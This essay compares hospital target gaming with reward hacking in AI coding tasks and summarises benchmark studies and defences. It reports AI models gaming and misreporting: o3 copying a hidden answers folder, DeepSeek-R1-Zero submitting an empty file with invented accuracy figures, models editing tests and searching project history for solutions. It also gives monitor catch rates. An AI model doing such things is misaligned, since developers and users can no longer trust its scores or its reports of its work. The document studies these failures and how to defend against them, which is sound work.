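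New short-stay units gave staff somewhere to put patients who were about to exceed six hours, which explains some of the growth. Gaming was also more common the closer a hospital came to the target, perhaps partly because fewer records had to be falsified to reach it. A hospital at 60 per cent would have to falsify the records of 35 patients in every hundred to reach 95 per cent, while one at 93 per cent would need to falsify only two. A hospital that close has probably already made the easy improvements, and the remaining obstacles are the shortage of ward beds and the habits of other departments, which emergency staff can't change. Hospital 3, which was furthest from the target, missed it. Its managers applied less pressure, and some of its clinicians refused to falsify records.

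Nobody outside the hospitals checked the times. Staff recorded when patients arrived and left, and managers could alter the figures again before sending them to the ministry. Tenbensel and colleagues think gaming was inevitable under those conditions, which strongly supports Chin's advice to make data hard to distort. A simple check would compare the time a patient left the emergency department with the time the same patient reached a ward. But it would miss needless moves to a short-stay unit, because the recorded times would be correct. To catch those, the ministry would have to change the measure, perhaps by counting the hours until a patient reaches a proper ward or goes home.

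Hamblin and Shuker warn that checking data costs money too. They would prefer the government, hospitals and the public to agree on local aims, so that staff have less reason to cheat. Lines wants routine tests for suspicious patterns, which are cheap because they use figures the hospitals already submit. But hospitals could learn to beat them. A clerk who knows someone is counting stays of exactly 360 minutes can write 352, which hides the rounding but leaves the spike before the deadline. A more careful clerk can write 340, which is further from the deadline.

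The study gives less support to the idea that slack reduces gaming. Hospital 4 spent the most on meeting the target, about $32 per emergency visit, and Hospital 1 spent the least, about $6, but both gamed heavily. Hospital 1 seems to have gamed because its managers pressed hard and its staff had few other options, as Chin would predict. Hospital 4 had money, a new building and the support of its senior managers, and the extra space gave it a new way to game.

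## The three ways in AI training and testing

AI developers also train and test their models against measures. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores each attempt. Training then makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. A test uses the same kind of grader but doesn't change the model. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes the usual setup for programming. The model gets a copy of a software project and a description of a bug, and is rewarded if its repaired version passes a hidden set of tests. Nobody has to judge the code by hand, so developers can do this on a very large scale. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task.

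### Joiner's list applied to a coding task

Chin writes about companies, and refers readers interested in AI alignment to Manheim and Garrabrant. Applying Joiner's list to AI models is therefore not Chin's idea, and it doesn't come from the AI studies below either. But the list does fit a coding task fairly well. Suppose a model has to write a function that says whether a number is prime, and the tests it can see try 7, 9 and 11. It can:

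1. Improve the system: write a function that works for any number.
2. Distort the system: write code that gives the right answers for 7, 9 and 11 and calls every other number "not prime".
3. Distort the data: edit the tests so that they accept anything, or return a special object that counts as equal to whatever the tests expect.

In the second case the tests are still accurate about the three numbers they try. In the third they are accurate about nothing.

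AI researchers make a similar distinction between reward tampering and reward gaming. Tampering means interfering with whatever produces the reward, such as a sensor or the memory that stores the score, and gaming means getting an undeserved reward without doing so. Tampering corresponds roughly to distorting the data, and gaming to distorting the system. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues trace the distinction to work by Everitt and colleagues in 2017 on agents that receive corrupted rewards, and to Leike and colleagues, who separated tampering from gaming in 2018. Skalse and colleagues call the distinction somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other bad outcome.

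Copying the answer is harder to classify because, as with Hunter's software team, it depends on what the work is for. A model that finds the official repair in a later version of the project has done the job if a user only wants the program repaired, but it distorts the system if a developer wants to know whether the model can repair programs by itself.

### Protecting the grader

Chin's first two remedies, making the system and the data hard to distort, are easier to test on AI models than on hospitals, because a computer can log every command. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft, and ran each model eight times on each task. The grader ran separately from the model's workspace, with its own clean copy of the checking code, and accepted only the files the task asked for.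 Before adopting a task, the organisers also told models to cheat on it, sometimes giving them the grader's source code.

Of the 2,912 trials, 38 (1.3 per cent) contained an attempt to exploit the scoring. Tampering never raised a score. One model, Inkling, edited the program that collects a project's changes to hide some that the task didn't allow, but the grader didn't use that copy of the program. GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to recover hidden answers by guessing the random seeds behind them. Eight attempts that exploited the tasks themselves did gain points. Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero, which lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points out of 100.

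Unlike New Zealand's hospitals, the models didn't keep their own records, and the result is good evidence for that arrangement. But the visible tests still weren't a good guide to the quality of the work. Models scored 18 points higher on the cases they could practise on than on hidden ones, and one in seven software attempts passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

Some of that gap came from distorting the system. Asked to make a small version of the Python language run faster, GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the software that runs them. But much of the gap involved no trick. The gap falls to 12 points without two tasks whose practice data deliberately came from a different setting, and the models had predicted a gap of only 5.5. They seem mostly to have overestimated how well honest work would hold up in new conditions. This is closer to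 the extremal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe than to anything on Joiner's list.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured what happens when the grader has less protection. It gave 13 older models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, multi-step data tasks that they could solve honestly or through shortcuts. One task was to search a large log file, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 found a folder of answers that the instructions didn't mention and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, worked out that the script never opened the file it required, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

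Thaman then restricted access to files, protected the grading code and checked each step. On average, exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs, while the success rate fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. Hamblin and Shuker warn that checking can be expensive in hospitals, but here it barely reduced honest work.

Some developers build the same defences into training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several that the company used for its first open-weight model:

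- It graded each code change in a separate environment, so that nothing else the model had altered could affect the tests.
- It deleted later project history that might reveal the solution.
- It had another model examine code that passed the tests, and gave no reward if that judge detected a hack.
- For tasks in a computer terminal, it had an adversarial agent try to get full marks with a wrong solution, and discarded every task where the agent succeeded.

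The added judge is probably the weakest of these. A hack that it misses still earns the full reward. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested model-based monitors on known cases of cheating. The monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cases in short programming problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent in larger software projects.

### Difficulty and permission to stop

Chin's third remedy, slack, is harder to apply to AI models. A model has no boss or bonus, but a task can be too hard for it, just as a target can be one that a factory can't meet.

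Gui gave nine models 20 repair tasks from three large open-source projects, and ran each model three times on each task. The models had no internet access, and Gui had removed all later versions of the code, so the official repairs were not available. Nearly every model looked for them anyway. Some searched the project's history, then deleted material in its version-control records, and finally the rest of the disk. More models tended to search on harder tasks. None did on two of the tasks, one of which only required correcting an email address in a copyright notice.

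This evidence is only suggestive. It comes from just 20 tasks, and Gui inferred their difficulty from how much the reward varied between attempts. The definition of cheating is also broad, since it includes listing the installed software libraries, which a programmer might do for honest reasons. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui reports separately as a baseline, showed almost none of this behaviour.

Thaman's better evidence comes from harder versions of the same tasks, which had more data and tighter limits but allowed the same shortcuts. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. It went from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from zero to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although a rise that small in a single model could be chance.

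Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because few trials in OWE-Bench contained an exploit even though its tasks are so hard that the best model scored only 54.6 per cent. One possible reason is that OWE-Bench has no pass mark, so a stuck model can still gain a few points by honest work. If Joiner's list carries over to AI, removing the target should reduce distortion, but nobody has tested this. The studies also define an exploit differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

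Zhong and colleagues made coding tasks impossible to pass honestly by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the correct answer was 4, a test might require 5, or the tests might require both 4 and 5. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any pass counted as cheating. In larger software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the tasks with one wrong test and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of short programming problems with one wrong test.

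Several changes to the set-up reduced the cheating:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Stricter instructions (short problems with contradictory tests) | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% |
| Tests that models can read but not edit | Less cheating, especially by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but code written to fit particular tests still got through |
| Hidden tests | Almost no successful cheating, but worse results on ordinary tasks |
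| An option to ask for human help (larger projects with contradictory tests) | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% and o3 from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

Making the tests read-only blocks one way of distorting the data but still allows distortion of the system, just as locking a warehouse would stop people from recounting widgets but not from shipping defective ones.

In these experiments, a model that found an error in a task could ask for help by submitting a set phrase, which ended the run at once. This option is the experiments' nearest counterpart to slack, but it is closer to what the commenter satisfice found missing from Joiner's list, the chance to say that the target is wrong, because slack would not help with an impossible task. The option made a very large difference for GPT-5 and o3. Reflection AI instead tries to keep impossible tasks out of training, because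 they can lead to hacking.

Extra time is a more literal form of slack, and it helps honest work. Cole and colleagues found that doubling the time limit on five OWE-Bench tasks raised the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by about 10 points. The result doesn't show whether extra time also reduces cheating.

### How a trained model differs from a pressed worker

Workers can tell the goal from the target. The staff who send old widgets past the counter know that the company has no more widgets to sell, and they would have no reason to do it without the quota. Training can produce the same behaviour without that knowledge. Suppose a model edits a test file in one attempt in a thousand, more or less by accident, and gets full marks. Training then makes it more likely to edit test files. Over millions of attempts this can become a habit, although nobody pressured the model and it never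 had to weigh the goal against the target. A grader that checks only the final answer gives a stolen answer the same reward as one the model worked out.

This is more like the ministry that rewarded clinics for noisy scores than like Joiner's factory. Training selects for whatever scored well, including behavior that scored well only because the grader made a mistake, so Goodhart's law covers it better than Joiner's list does.

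It also makes the problem harder to undo. A plant manager can end the recounting by dropping the quota, but a model may keep a trick it learned in training after the reason for it has gone. Gui thinks this explains the searches for answers that weren't there, and calls them a "learned shortcut" from training environments that leaked the solution, but didn't train any models to check. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and the same initial training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which then learned mainly through reinforcement learning, exploited the scoring in 13.9 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from examples, did so in 0.6 per cent. The two also differed in other parts of their later training, so the comparison supports Gui's explanation but doesn't prove it.

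Still, a finished model can respond to an explanation of the goal much as a worker would. Stricter wording alone almost stopped GPT-5 from cheating in the short problems. Joiner's list therefore fits a model in testing or in use better than one in training.

Better graders help in both settings, but Skalse and colleagues proved a limit on what they can guarantee. In their terms, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks the first higher and the true reward ranks the second higher. If *J* is the average total reward that a policy earns, this means:

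*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(first) > *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(second), but *J*<sub>true</sub>(first) < *J*<sub>true</sub>(second).

They illustrate it with a robot that has to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it is safe as long as the robot either cleans a given room or doesn't, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner.

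The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. One policy might clean only the attic, with a probability of 0.6, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with a probability of 0.5. The first scores higher on the proxy (0.6 against 0.5), but the second is worth more to the owner (1.5 against 0.6). Skalse and colleagues show that if every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only when the proxy or the true reward is constant, or when the two rank all policies identically. Other unhackable proxies exist for a limited set of policies.

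Under this definition, a single bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never find it. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how often models will hack a grader, and it is compatible with the low rates in OWE-Bench. It does mean that a developer who leaves something out of the reward usually can't rule out hacking altogether, though the developer can still follow the advice to "make it difficult to distort the system".

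### AI companies and their leaderboard scores

The people who build models are under the kind of pressure Joiner had in mind. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from its wins and losses, and a high ranking brings a company publicity. Singh and colleagues found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

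Part of the benefit is luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will on average score about 20 points too high. This is regressional failure again, but here the company exploits it. On Joiner's list, publishing only the best score counts as distorting the data, because it changes which result the public sees without changing the model.

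Real versions aren't identical, and choosing the one that visitors prefer can be a sensible product decision. Two different versions of another model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The total advantage is hard to estimate. The paper gives the gain in its simulation as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. These figures can't both be right, because more versions should bring a larger gain.

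Companies can also distort the system by training for the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on questions like those in the Arena. When the share of Arena data in the mixture rose from zero to 70 per cent, their win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Companies that test more versions also collect more of this data.

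Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and has an interest in stricter rules for its larger rivals, but the proposals make sense regardless. Publishing every score would make the data much harder to distort. With a limit of three versions, and under the same assumption about chance, the best of three identical copies would score only about 8 points too high. Neither rule would stop a company from training on the Arena's questions. To detect that, someone would have to test the models on questions they weren't trained on.
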